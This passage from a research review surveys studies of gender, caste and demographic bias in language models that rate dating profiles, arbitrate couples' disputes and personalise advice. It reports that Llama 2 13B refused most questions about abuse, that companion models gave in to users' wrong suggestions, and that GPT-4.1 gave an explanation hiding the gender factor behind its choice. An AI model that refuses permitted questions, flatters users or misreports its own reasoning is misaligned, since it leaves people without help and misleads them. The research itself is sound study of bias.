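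The researchers then gave shortened versions of six profiles to 14 models and 198 people. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, but the models' ratings were more extreme. In one version of the test, people gave the attractive profiles 5.57 and the unattractive ones 2.79, while the models gave them 6.23 and 2.22. Disagreement among people may explain part of this, because a few readers who like an unpopular person pull that person's average towards the middle.

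The people disagreed with each other, and differences between the profiles accounted for only about 55% of the variation in their individual ratings. The rest came from how generous each person was, what each person liked, and error. A model could predict the average reader's ratings perfectly without predicting any of this remaining variation, which includes the private tastes that matter so much in speed dating.

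Changing the gender of the people in the profiles did not significantly change the models' ratings. When Dominic became Dominique and "he" became "she", the models' overall average went from 4.22 to 4.21. A separate profile for Alex Wilson scored between 5.28 and 5.39 whether the pronouns were "he", "she" or "they". Mahmud and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the models are free of gender bias, because the researchers changed only names and pronouns.

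A model that treats men and women equally may still not allow for different tastes. On average, people liked Theo, who was rather reserved and not always available, more than Priya, but the models ranked Priya higher. A dating service that sorted profiles by these ratings would put Priya first for everybody, including users who would get on better with Theo. The models had no information about any particular user, though, so the study doesn't show that they would have ignored a user who said they liked reserved people.

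A shared standard has a larger effect when a model must choose one person. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose a work partner from six candidates who differed only in personality. In 150 trials it chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open-minded one 33 times and the anxious one 14 times. It never chose the outgoing, agreeable or balanced candidates. Giving the model a personality of its own in another 225 trials changed which of the leading candidates it picked, but it still never picked the agreeable one. The ranking may not carry over to dating, since people want different things from a colleague and a lover. But a matchmaker that always introduces its first choice would also never introduce a candidate who is always a close second.

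### Does the chooser's gender matter?

Mahmud and colleagues changed the gender of the person being rated, and Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, also changed the gender of the person choosing. They told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter, an attractive man earning $80,000 a year, and had it choose between Veronica, who had average looks and earned $90,000, and Flora, who was very attractive and earned $70,000. The model chose Flora. As Kate, whose looks and income were the same as Peter's, it then chose between two men who matched Veronica and Flora, and picked the richer, less attractive one.

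The prompt said nothing about what Peter or Kate wanted, so the difference came from the model. When the researchers asked for its reasons, its answer was that Kate might value compatibility and long-term stability. The answer did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed. A user who read only this explanation could not tell that a man in Kate's position would have received different advice.

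This pair of questions is only an example and isn't enough to establish how often GPT-4.1 makes such choices. The model's answers fit a common belief about men and women. But in the 43-country study of ideal partners, women overstated how much earning potential affected their feelings and men understated it, so the answers may be closer to what people say they want than to what attracts them. The model could also be exaggerating a real difference between men and women by always giving the most common answer for each group.

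Peter's taste was also easy to override. When Gu and colleagues added a list of other men's choices, most of which went against Peter's expected preference, GPT-4.1 switched to Veronica. Yet it had answered a general question about dating by saying that people follow their own preferences more than social patterns.

Researchers have also run a much larger dating simulation, in which agents powered by GPT-4o judged real dating-app profiles in more than 80,000 interactions. Education was the strongest predictor of desirability across demographic groups. Agents playing women prioritised men's income, while agents playing men emphasised women's age. The agents' reasons resembled those documented in people, but the agents may still have given those reasons too much weight. The number of simulated choices makes the estimate of GPT-4o's preferences precise, but to find out whether those preferences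 reproduce or exaggerate human ones, researchers would need to compare them with real users' choices among the same profiles.

### Preferences written into the prompt

Such a comparison is informative only if the researchers have not already given the model the answer. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Chinese marriage market of 50 men and 50 women. Each agent had an age, income, education, family background, housing status and attractiveness level. The male agents gave most weight to appearance, and the female agents to housing, income and education.

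In private prompts, the researchers had instructed each male agent to put appearance first and each female agent to put housing and income ahead of looks. They based these instructions on an experiment in which Chinese participants chose between possible partners, and they checked the agents' rankings against a statistical model of the same experiment.

The check used Kendall's τ (tau), which is roughly the share of candidate pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The table converts τ into the share of pairs in the same order, leaving out ties. Guessing would give 50%.

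| Instructions | Male agents' agreement with the human-based ranking | Female agents' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stated, three models | 83–85% | 75–82% |
| Preferences not stated | 64% | 70% |

The top row mostly shows that the models can follow instructions, so the bottom row is better evidence of what a model assumes by itself. Without the instructions, the agents agreed only modestly with the human data and did not reproduce its pattern of gender differences. Part of the drop may be because the version without stated preferences also lacked the step-by-step reasoning that the others used.

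The instructions also limited how much the male agents' preferences could differ. Every male agent received the same instructions, which let him consider his own age and circumstances but not change the order of priorities set for his gender. No male agent could therefore value education more than looks, although the human experiment had found that preferences varied by social class as well as gender.

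The matches show how similar the men's tastes were. Fan and colleagues paired the agents with the Gale–Shapley algorithm, in which the men propose and each woman keeps the best offer so far. On average, a man ended up with a woman he ranked 17th out of 50. That figure would have been about 4 if the men's tastes had been random and unrelated, because few of them would have competed for the same woman, and 25.5 if they had all ranked the women identically. Real people share standards too, so some competition is realistic, but here the prompts created it.

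Fan and colleagues also let the agents meet as many as 25 randomly chosen candidates at a time and learn from who accepted or rejected them. The resulting couples rated each other slightly higher than couples matched by Gale–Shapley (56.0 versus 54.9 out of 100). But these ratings come from the same scripted preferences, so they don't show whether real couples would be happier.

A prompt can supply the standard less openly. In their simulated speed dates, Shang and colleagues instructed the observer model to judge couples by established theories, including the theory that people like those who resemble them. If the model gave similar couples high scores, it might only have been following that instruction. Ye and colleagues set up each simulated dater individually, based partly on how a real participant had divided 100 points among six qualities in a partner.

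In *Sima AIunty*, an audit of caste bias, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 real profiles from an Indian matrimonial website and varied only the caste and income on each. Five models rated the profiles from 1 to 10 on social acceptance, cultural compatibility and the stability of the marriage. The prompt partly scripted these judgments by asking the models to rate from the viewpoint of a 25-year-old of a stated caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family".

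GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 clearly favoured matches within a caste. The traditional caste order placed Brahmins at the top and Dalits, who were treated as untouchable, at the bottom. From a Brahmin man's viewpoint, GPT-5-nano rated the social acceptance of a Dalit woman about 3.3 points below that of a Brahmin woman. From a Dalit man's viewpoint, it rated a Brahmin woman about 3.8 points below a Dalit woman. Income did little to offset caste. For male evaluators, each step of distance between the two castes lowered the acceptance rating by about 1.0 point, while a drop from the highest income bracket to the lowest lowered it by only 0.3. The same two changes lowered the rating for the marriage's stability by 0.5 and 0.6 points, respectively.

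The prompt encouraged part of this pattern by naming both castes, mentioning a traditional family and asking about social acceptance. A low rating could even accurately predict how relatives would react, since only about 5% of marriages in a 2012 Indian survey were between people of different castes. The audit had no ratings from real people for comparison, so it can't show whether the models exaggerated the prejudice. It also didn't test whether an evaluator's statement that caste did not matter to them would have outweighed the group pattern.

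The five models' ratings also agreed less with one another than those of the models that rated the invented students. Gemini's ratings differed most by caste, while Qwen2 1.5B, a very small model, gave nearly uniform ratings. BharatGPT, a model built for Indian languages, also rated Dalit candidates lower.

### Models that play a boyfriend or girlfriend

Some people use language models as romantic companions, and the models' answers in that role can reflect gendered expectations. In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) assigned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the role of the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner, and in some tests gave the user a role too. In three experiments about abusive and controlling relationships, they compared these answers with the same models' answers without any assigned role.

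One experiment adapted the word-matching task of Bai and colleagues. Models assigned words such as "powerful" and "timid" to a man's or a woman's name, or to one word of another pair, such as "attractive" and "ugly". Larger models generally showed more bias. The effect of giving a model a role depended on the topic of the words. In Llama 3 70B, female roles produced the most bias on words about abuse and psychological harm but the least on words about submissiveness, where the model without a role showed the most.

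In another experiment, the user described mistreating the companion, for instance by being upset that dinner wasn't ready, and the model named the emotion it would feel. It chose from nine options, three of which people associate with men (such as anger), three with women (such as sympathy) and three with neither. The score was the relative change from the model without a role:

stereotype score = (share with role − share without role) / share without role

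If a model chose emotions associated with women 20% of the time without a role and 30% of the time as a girlfriend, its score would be 0.5. A score of 0 means the role made no difference.

Roles changed the models' answers, but not consistently in the stereotyped direction. In abusive situations, models in female roles chose emotions associated with women less often, on average, than models without a role. Anger was an exception for Llama 3 70B, which chose it more often in male roles than in female or neutral ones in abusive situations, and more often chose distress in those other roles. When it could name any emotion, it answered with anger most often as a husband but more often with hurt as a boyfriend, so gender alone does not explain the difference.

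The last experiment tested whether companions gave in to the user. The model had to say whether a situation was abusive or controlling, and the right answer was always yes. Before the model answered, the user suggested either the right answer or the wrong one. Suppose a model without a role is right 90% of the time after a right suggestion and 70% after a wrong one, a gap of 20 points. If the gap grows to 40 points when the model plays a boyfriend, the user's influence has doubled, which Grogan and colleagues score as 1.

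The researchers expected female companions to be more compliant. The Llama 3 models showed the opposite, most clearly in controlling situations, where male companions followed the user's suggestions most and female companions least. The Llama 2 models became less open to influence when given a role, and sometimes went against the user's suggestion whether it was right or wrong.

Refusals make the Llama 2 results hard to interpret. In the experiment on users' influence, Llama 2 13B left almost 90% of the questions about abuse unanswered, and its female companions answered less often than its male ones. Its scores on abuse therefore reflect only the few questions it answered. The Llama 3 models answered far more often, including every question about emotions, so their results are more reliable. But the researchers usually ran each prompt only about three times, and all five models are now several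 generations old.

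## Do models side with women or men in couples' disputes?

When a married couple disagree and neither is clearly at fault, language models tend to side with the woman. For *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) wrote 29 short disputes between spouses about subjects such as childcare, money and sex. In one, the first spouse wants to invite friends over and the second says they have no time to host. The researchers gave the spouses women's names, men's names or gender-neutral names such as Robin and Charlie, in all nine combinations, and asked 13 models who was right. Every model favoured women over people with neutral names, and people with neutral names over men.

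A model may also prefer whoever comes first in the text, so the researchers compared both orders. An answer counted as −1 if the model chose the first spouse and +1 if it chose the second. The bias score for a woman against a man is:

bias = average score with the man first − average score with the woman first

A model that always sides with the woman averages +1 when the man comes first and −1 when the woman does, so its bias is 2. Always siding with the man gives a bias of −2, and always picking the first spouse gives 0, because the average is −1 in both orders. GPT-4o's bias was 0.386, so it chose the woman about 60% of the time. The table converts other scores the same way. Its last column comes from a second set of 80 disputes, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked.

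| Model | Bias, 29 disputes | How often it chose the woman | How often it chose the woman, 80 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 1.269 | 82% | not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.700 | 68% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.624 | 66% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.386 | 60% | 69% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.245 | 56% | 51% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.218 | 55% | 57% |

The bias had the same direction in the second set, but its size depended on the particular disputes. In the first set, GPT-4o chose the woman 77% of the time in disputes about friends and 58% in disputes about chores. In the second set, it chose her 68% of the time for friends and 81% for chores. The first set had only three or four disputes on each of these subjects, so differences between subjects mean little.

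The models also had to pick a side. When a model declined, Levy and colleagues reworded the question until it chose, in one version by adding that the right answer would win a million dollars. The scores therefore show which side a model favors when forced to choose. A chatbot that is free to tell a couple that both have a point might show less bias, or might show it in ways that a forced choice can't measure.

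In 16 of the 29 disputes, the first spouse has a role that the researchers call traditionally male, such as insisting that the other stay at home with the children. Most models leaned further towards the second spouse in these disputes, whatever names the spouses had. Levy and colleagues conclude that models go against the stereotype of male authority and may treat relationships as a female domain. But the first spouse often makes demands. In one dispute, that spouse comes home drunk and wants sex when the other does not. A judge who had never heard of gender roles would side with the second spouse, so this preference is weak evidence about gender, and the effect of swapping the names is better evidence.

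The researchers also report that, for most models, the names mattered less in traditional disputes. That would make sense if gender matters more when the facts favour neither side. However, their figures are inconsistent, because the score for text-davinci-002 across all disputes (1.27) is higher than its score for either type alone (0.68 and 1.25), which is impossible for an average.

### When the user admits to bad behaviour

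People who consult a chatbot about a quarrel usually describe what they did and ask whether it was reasonable. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of request with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios about couples, colleagues and strangers. In each scenario, the user describes something they did wrong, such as listening to a partner's private voice recordings out of insecurity.

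Language models wrote the scenarios without mentioning gender, and other models checked them for hidden gender cues. The researchers made two versions of each scenario about a couple, one told by a man with a girlfriend and one told by a woman with a boyfriend. Ten models answered both versions in their own words.

All ten models were harsher on men. On average, they fully blamed male users 23 percentage points more often than female users, and the share of the reply that expressed empathy for the user was 9 points lower for men. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90.2% of the men and 67.9% of the women, and devoted 9.6% of its reply to empathy for men and 15.5% for women. The gap in full blame ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5, which blamed nearly everyone, to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. The gaps tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious.

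Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the replies. A reply that mentions "your girlfriend" reveals the genders, so a scorer with the same bias could exaggerate the gap. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4 and found a gap in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, but two models can share a bias. Three people provided a more reassuring check by comparing 200 pairs of replies without knowing what the study was testing. Their majority verdicts agreed with the scorer's 76–83% of the time, depending on the measure.

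The bigger problem is that swapping the user's gender also swaps the partner's. A model could be harsher on the man because it holds men to a stricter standard, or because it takes misconduct more seriously when it affects a woman. The results for couples can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the scenarios about colleagues and strangers, the researchers changed only the user's gender and left the other person's unstated. The average gap in full blame was about 6 points, and GPT-5.4's was 2.6. This suggests that the partner's gender produced much of the gap among couples, but quarrels at work differ from quarrels at home in other ways too.

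### Whose gender changes the verdict?

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separately varied the gender of each person in a conflict. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Each post involved one other person, often but not always a romantic partner, and at least 70% of the readers' votes agreed. GPT-4o rewrote every post in four versions, one for each combination of the poster's and the other person's gender (male or female). Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

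The table gives the results as odds, the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame. A figure below 1 means blame became less likely.

| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Changes that favoured women | Odds of blame if the poster is a woman | Odds of blame if the other party is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
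| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

The models were somewhat more lenient towards women who posted, but the other person's gender mattered more. The models were much harsher on posters whose conduct affected a woman.

These odds can make gender seem to matter more often than it does. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 50% chance of blame to 90%, but a 1% chance to only 8.5%, and in most posts the models were very unlikely to blame the poster. Some verdicts would also have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again. These random changes should favour men and women equally often, so a fairer measure is the number of changes that favoured women minus the number that favoured men. For GPT-5 mini, this difference was 4.8% of all comparisons, and for the other models it was between 1.7% and 5.2%.

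The title of GAMA-Bench's paper, *Harsher on Male?*, probably describes the smaller part of what it found. GAMA-Bench changed both partners' genders at once, turning a man with a girlfriend into a woman with a boyfriend. If we combine the two effects measured here to match that change, the other party's gender accounts for between 74% and 92% of the total, depending on the model (on the logarithmic scale of the researchers' regression). The proportion may differ in GAMA-Bench, which used different models and made-up conflicts.

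Changing one partner's gender also changes whether a couple is same-sex or different-sex, and models may treat the two differently. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, made the same four versions of 475 posts from a relationship-advice forum. A Llama model recognised the relationship in 79% of the posts when both people were men and in 73% when both were women. For the GPT model and Grok, recognition varied by little more than a percentage point.

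Such differences don't seem to explain the bias in blame. If the models were more lenient towards same-sex couples, they would have assigned less blame in posts with two men and in posts with two women than the separate effects of gender predict, but Sharma and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. They also repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance, where the type of couple could not matter. Making the other party a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2. The effect therefore extends beyond couples, though it appears to be stronger among them.

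### Why would a model favour women?

Protective stereotypes could explain why the other party's gender matters so much. If a model treats women as kinder and more easily hurt than men, it should rate the same conduct as more harmful, and the person affected as more in need of protection, when that person is a woman. Its verdict should change most often in the cases where these ratings rise most.

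Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation by having the models rate the other party on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was changed from a man to a woman, the models rated the harm she had suffered 0.3 to 0.5 points higher and her responsibility for the conflict lower by about as much. In three of the four models, verdicts were more likely to shift against the poster when ratings of harm, sympathy and reasonableness had risen more. Ratings of her need for protection predicted these shifts less consistently. The results partly support the explanation, but a model might also rate a woman as more harmed because it has already taken her side.

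A similar pattern appears in judgments unrelated to couples. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten recent models whether it would be acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six found it more acceptable to abuse a man. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for a woman and 6.10 for a man, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 4.79 and 5.06. The researchers cite experiments in which people were also more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, and a study in which people's judgments of a choice did not depend on whether a man or a woman had made it. In both people and models, the gender of the person harmed may matter more than the gender of the person who acts.

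Three of the ten models showed no gender gap. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time, including when the question was about torture. A model that always gives the same answer can't show a gap, so these results don't establish that the three would judge a couple's quarrel fairly. They do show that the bias in one company's model doesn't reliably predict the bias in another's. Bolzoni and Capraro also found opposite biases among the ten models when the models had to guess whether a boy or a girl had written a sentence.

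A model given only the genders might have some reason to treat a man's shove as more serious than a woman's, since men are on average stronger and a shove from a stronger person is more dangerous. If this explains the models' judgments, the gap should be large for violence and small or absent for conduct where strength is irrelevant.

GAMA-Bench provides mixed evidence on this. The gaps in condemning words and in how serious the reply made the situation sound were largest for mild violence, as the explanation predicts. But the gap in full blame was smallest for violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. Listening to someone's recordings seems unlikely to harm a girlfriend so much more than a boyfriend. Even where average harm does differ, the average should count for less the more clearly the user describes the actual harm.

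Tuning could also have overcorrected. If developers trained models to take the mistreatment of women seriously but paid less attention to the mistreatment of men, the gap should be small before tuning and larger afterwards. It should also be largest for the kinds of harm developers had in mind. Bolzoni and Capraro's results fit the second prediction. The average gap was 2.13 points for abuse, which people often discuss as violence against women, and only 0.78 for torture.

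Si and colleagues tested the first prediction on a small Qwen model. Its gap in full blame was 7.5 points before tuning, 25.6 in the version tuned to follow instructions, and 38.4 in the version tuned to reason before answering. The untuned version rarely put full blame on anyone, which left less room for a gap. Still, the result suggests that tuning can widen this bias. It also suggests that reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce the bias, although it weakened some stereotypes in Apsel and Jones's word-matching tests.

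Levy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about safety measures. In one series of OpenAI models, the bias towards women fell from 0.97 in text-davinci-003 to 0.62 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had more safety training. But the pattern did not hold outside that series. The four other models without reported safety measures had an average bias of 0.43, slightly below the 0.46 average of the seven models with them. Since models without such measures also favoured women, safety training can't be the only cause. Fernandes (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, conjectures that both the training text and later tuning contribute, which is compatible with all these results.

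In *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales studied the forum that supplied Sharma and colleagues' posts and concluded that the poster's gender did not bias readers' verdicts. This makes it less likely that models learned their leniency towards female posters from the forum's text. But the study did not test whether readers are harsher when the other party is a woman, and the other party's gender had a larger effect on the models than the poster's.

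### Gender in place of the facts

A bias towards women contradicts the stereotype that men should have the last word at home, and a test only for hostility to women would not detect it. But it can lead a model to judge a dispute by gender instead of by what happened. In one post that Sharma and colleagues used, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will justify the extra rent and debt. When the partner was a boyfriend, all four models found the man blameless, and several called his financial concerns valid or reasonable. When the partner was a girlfriend, three of the four blamed him. GPT-5 mini's explanation was that he had put pressure on her career decisions, and Llama's was that he had put his finances ahead of her ambitions.

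Either verdict is defensible, since a person can reasonably worry about debt and can also be too quick to judge what a partner's degree is worth. But the man's reasons and the partner's wish to study were the same in both versions. As with GPT-4.1's choices for Peter and Kate, a user who saw only one answer could not tell that gender had changed it.

When a model judges the poster more harshly because the other party is a woman, its verdict sometimes matches the one readers gave. Models are generally reluctant to blame the person telling the story, and *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, 2025) found five models more lenient than the forum's readers on 847 posts. Among the posts where Llama began to blame the poster once the other party was a woman, readers had blamed the poster in 44%, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict stayed the same. In those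 44%, Llama was too lenient when the same conduct affected a man. In the other 56%, it blamed someone whom readers had cleared once the other party was a woman.

Leniency can also harm the women it favours. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to listen to her boyfriend's recordings may want to know how he is likely to feel, and she learns less about that from a reply that focuses on her insecurity. Models that favour women in these disputes also may not favour their interests in other settings. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after examining how four companies' models advise men and women on negotiating pay.

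In real quarrels, the model usually gets only one partner's account. In a story carried by the radio station KSMU (2025), an interviewee told a reporter who had used ChatGPT as a couples' counsellor that the chatbot might be unable to hold her accountable if she left out necessary details. Such omissions also leave the model with fewer facts to offset any assumptions it makes about women and men.

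## Do models guess what users want from the group they seem to belong to?

A language model may tailor its answer to a group that the user never mentioned, which researchers call implicit personalisation. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration or writes "no cap", slang for "no lie". The user has not stated a race or an age, but the model may still recommend different films than it otherwise would. In the studies of quarrels, the prompts indicated each person's gender with a name, a pronoun or a word such as "girlfriend". Here the model has only hints, and it guesses the user's own group.

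### How a guess can outweigh a stated wish

Suppose Ruth tells a dating assistant about her baking and her yoga class, and remarks that daily messages feel like homework. Later she asks how often a new partner should write to her. The baking and yoga may lead the model to treat her as a woman. If it also associates women with wanting frequent contact, its advice can draw on both that association and her remark. If it gives her remark too little weight, it will recommend more frequent messages than she wants.

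A model should also give less weight to a guessed group than to a stated one. Suppose women's desire for daily contact averages 7 and men's averages 5, and Ruth's hobbies make it 70% likely that she is a woman. If her hobbies are otherwise unrelated to that desire, the best estimate before considering her remark is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4. A model that treats its guess as fact will start from 7.

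### Reading out the model's picture of the user

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models make such guesses and whether the guesses can override what a user has stated. They built 14,000 conversations for three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each one, a simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating an age, gender, race or economic status, and then asked for advice six times. Each request used a template with a blank, such as "I am really into ___. Do you have any recommendations?" The researchers filled the blanks with neutral items, such as bread, or with items that people associate with a group, such as beer for men and miso soup for Asian people. In some conversations, the items clashed with the user's stated group, as when a man asked about clothing design.

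To measure how the model represented the user, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and used a probe, as Sancheti and colleagues did with names, to predict the user's group from the model's internal numbers at that point. They had trained the probe only on introductions, so it had not learned to associate miso soup with any group. They also asked the models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests, such as asking for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture.

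When users had not stated a group, the models named the stereotyped one in reply to a direct question at most 2% of the time. But after six requests about items associated with Asian people, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. The figures for Llama were 24.6% and zero. Llama's festival story described Korean street food and K-pop. Users will therefore learn little by asking a model what it has assumed about them.

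The models inferred users' groups more accurately when users stated them, but they still made errors. According to the probe, Llama assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when their interests clashed with their stated gender. Stereotyped interests had a stronger effect on Gemma. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe indicated the stereotyped group in 56–74% of conversations and the stated group in 24–39%. The models' visible answers changed less. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the wrong group more often in its indirect answers, by 8 to 26 percentage points, and only for gender.

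Six stereotyped interests in a row are fair evidence about someone who has not stated their gender, but they are not a good reason to doubt a man who has just said he is a man. Some of the apparent doubt may come from the probe, though. After neutral conversations, it tended to classify the users of Llama and Gemma as children, although nothing in the text suggested a child. It may therefore be less reliable on long conversations than on the short introductions it was trained on. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested stated identities rather than stated wishes. Their results show that a guess can override a stated fact about the user, and we can only infer that it could override Ruth's remark in the same way.

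### A guess about the person or an echo of the topic?

Yan and colleagues asked five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to recommend five films, either after a conversation containing hints associated with a group or after a matched neutral one. The hints reliably changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups tested, depending on the model. Hints associated with Black people and with children affected every model's recommendations, while hints associated with white people affected none. The more a hint changed a model's internal numbers, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. But the researchers acknowledge that the internal change could reflect the subject of the hint rather than a guess about who the user is. For example, a model can recommend a Korean film because the user discussed K-pop, without guessing the user's race.

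*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), by Neplenbroek's research group, gives some support to this explanation. In high-stakes scenarios, models often gave different answers to users from different groups, but the differences were small and came mainly from the topics the users had discussed. The models were poor at inferring demographics from a conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also found that different signals of the same group change answers in different ways.

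It is often sensible for a model to use the topics a user mentions. If Ruth likes baking, a cookery class is a reasonable idea for a date, but a change in the model's advice about who should pay would be harder to justify, because baking has no bearing on that. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether a user's political opinions affected ChatGPT's answers on other subjects. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, either as custom instructions or through its memory feature, which stores details for later chats. In new chats, they asked eight questions that were not directly about those subjects. Replies to the Republican user used the words "economy" and "local" more, while replies to the Democratic user used "democracy" and "global" more.

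The study was small and relied largely on the researchers' reading of the replies. Opinions on guns and abortion are good evidence of someone's politics, so ChatGPT's guess may have been right. But the user had not asked for answers that matched her politics. With memory switched on, a wrong guess could also affect every later conversation.

### When the user states the group

When a user has not described their tastes, models can also guess them from the user's stated group. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) includes a request to Grok 4 for a caption and accessories that would make a hatchback reflect its owner's personality. The owner had stated their sex but had not described their personality. Grok suggested rugged textures and a no-nonsense tone for a man, and pastel colours and flower patterns for a woman.

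It is a more serious failure if the user has stated an interest and the model sets it aside. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, looked at this in university recommendations. They created 360 student profiles by combining three gender labels (male, female and transgender), three economic classes and 40 nationalities, and had three small open models recommend master's programmes. They sorted the programmes into five broad subject areas and scored how well each recommendation fitted the student's interests:

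alignment = subject areas in both lists / subject areas in either list

An engineering student offered a programme classed as both engineering and social science scores 0.5. If the programme is classed only as social science, the score is 0.

| Student's gender label | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Female | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Transgender | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

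All three models gave men the best-aligned recommendations. Shailya and colleagues conclude that stereotypes override the skills a user has described. The alignment scores alone can't establish this, because the researchers do not specify which prompt produced them, and their basic prompt did not mention a field of study. A prompt that described a strong engineering background provides better evidence. Women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy, though the researchers give no separate alignment score for that prompt.

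The stereotyping was clearest for transgender students. When the prompt gave only a gender, Mistral most often recommended computer science to men and women, but social work to transgender students. Llama most often suggested computer science to men, data science to women and gender studies to transgender students. The models seem to have treated being transgender as an academic interest. Similarly, the models that Ghosal and colleagues tested steered conversations with queer characters towards identity.

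In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how six models' advice changed when users disclosed autism. One question was whether an anxious user should go on a date that friends had arranged or stay at home. When the user disclosed autism, five of the six models shifted towards advising against the date. The effect was larger for other social events. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline an invitation 74% of the time if they had disclosed autism and 16% of the time if they had not.

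The researchers also compared the effect of a user disclosing autism with the effect of a user stating the stereotyped traits directly. In the dating scenarios, the two did not match closely. The models' responses may therefore reflect caution about causing an anxious person stress, rather than an assumption that autistic people have no interest in romance. The user was also undecided, so the audit does not show that a model would discourage an autistic person who had said she wanted to go.

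Of eleven autistic adults who saw examples of the advice, some found it supportive and others found it infantilising. One objected that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". But some autistic people disclose their autism because they want more personal advice, and a model that ignored the disclosure would not serve them well either.

### Can developers stop the guessing?

*The LLM Wears Prada* (Luca, Beneduce and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling models not to stereotype changes how they guess a person's gender. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used the purchase histories of 3,449 Amazon customers to guess whether each was a man or a woman, with F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.70. When the prompt also asked for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes, the models gave no usable answer in 2–7% of cases and worded some of their guesses more cautiously,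 but their F1 scores fell by only about 0.01.

The products associated with each gender changed without becoming neutral. Under the new instruction, cooking equipment no longer featured among the products that most strongly distinguished the customers Gemma 3 27B classified as women, but make-up and skirts did. Video games and computer processors still pointed to men. Some of the models' associations were also false. Among the real customers, the odds of having bought a DVD player were about six times as high for women as for men, yet all five models associated DVD players with men. (That ratio may be unreliable, because the researchers included categories with as few as 33 entries.)

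The models could hardly have obeyed the instruction, since guessing someone's gender from their shopping requires generalising about men and women. Yan and colleagues ran a fairer test by telling models to ignore demographics while recommending films, which doesn't require guessing anyone's gender. Their instruction had a small effect on Qwen3-8B, but it sometimes moved Mistral 7B's recommendations further towards the group that the hints suggested.

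Changing the model's internal numbers worked better than giving it an instruction. Yan and colleagues identified the direction in which a set of hints shifted those numbers and removed that direction while the model answered. In Qwen3-8B, this moved the recommendations up to nine times as far from their original content as the instruction did. In one test on Mistral, removing the gender direction reduced the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points, or nearly one film in a list of five, and left the share of race-stereotyped films almost unchanged. But in Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also reduced recommendations associated with the user's age, which could make the recommendations worse for a child.

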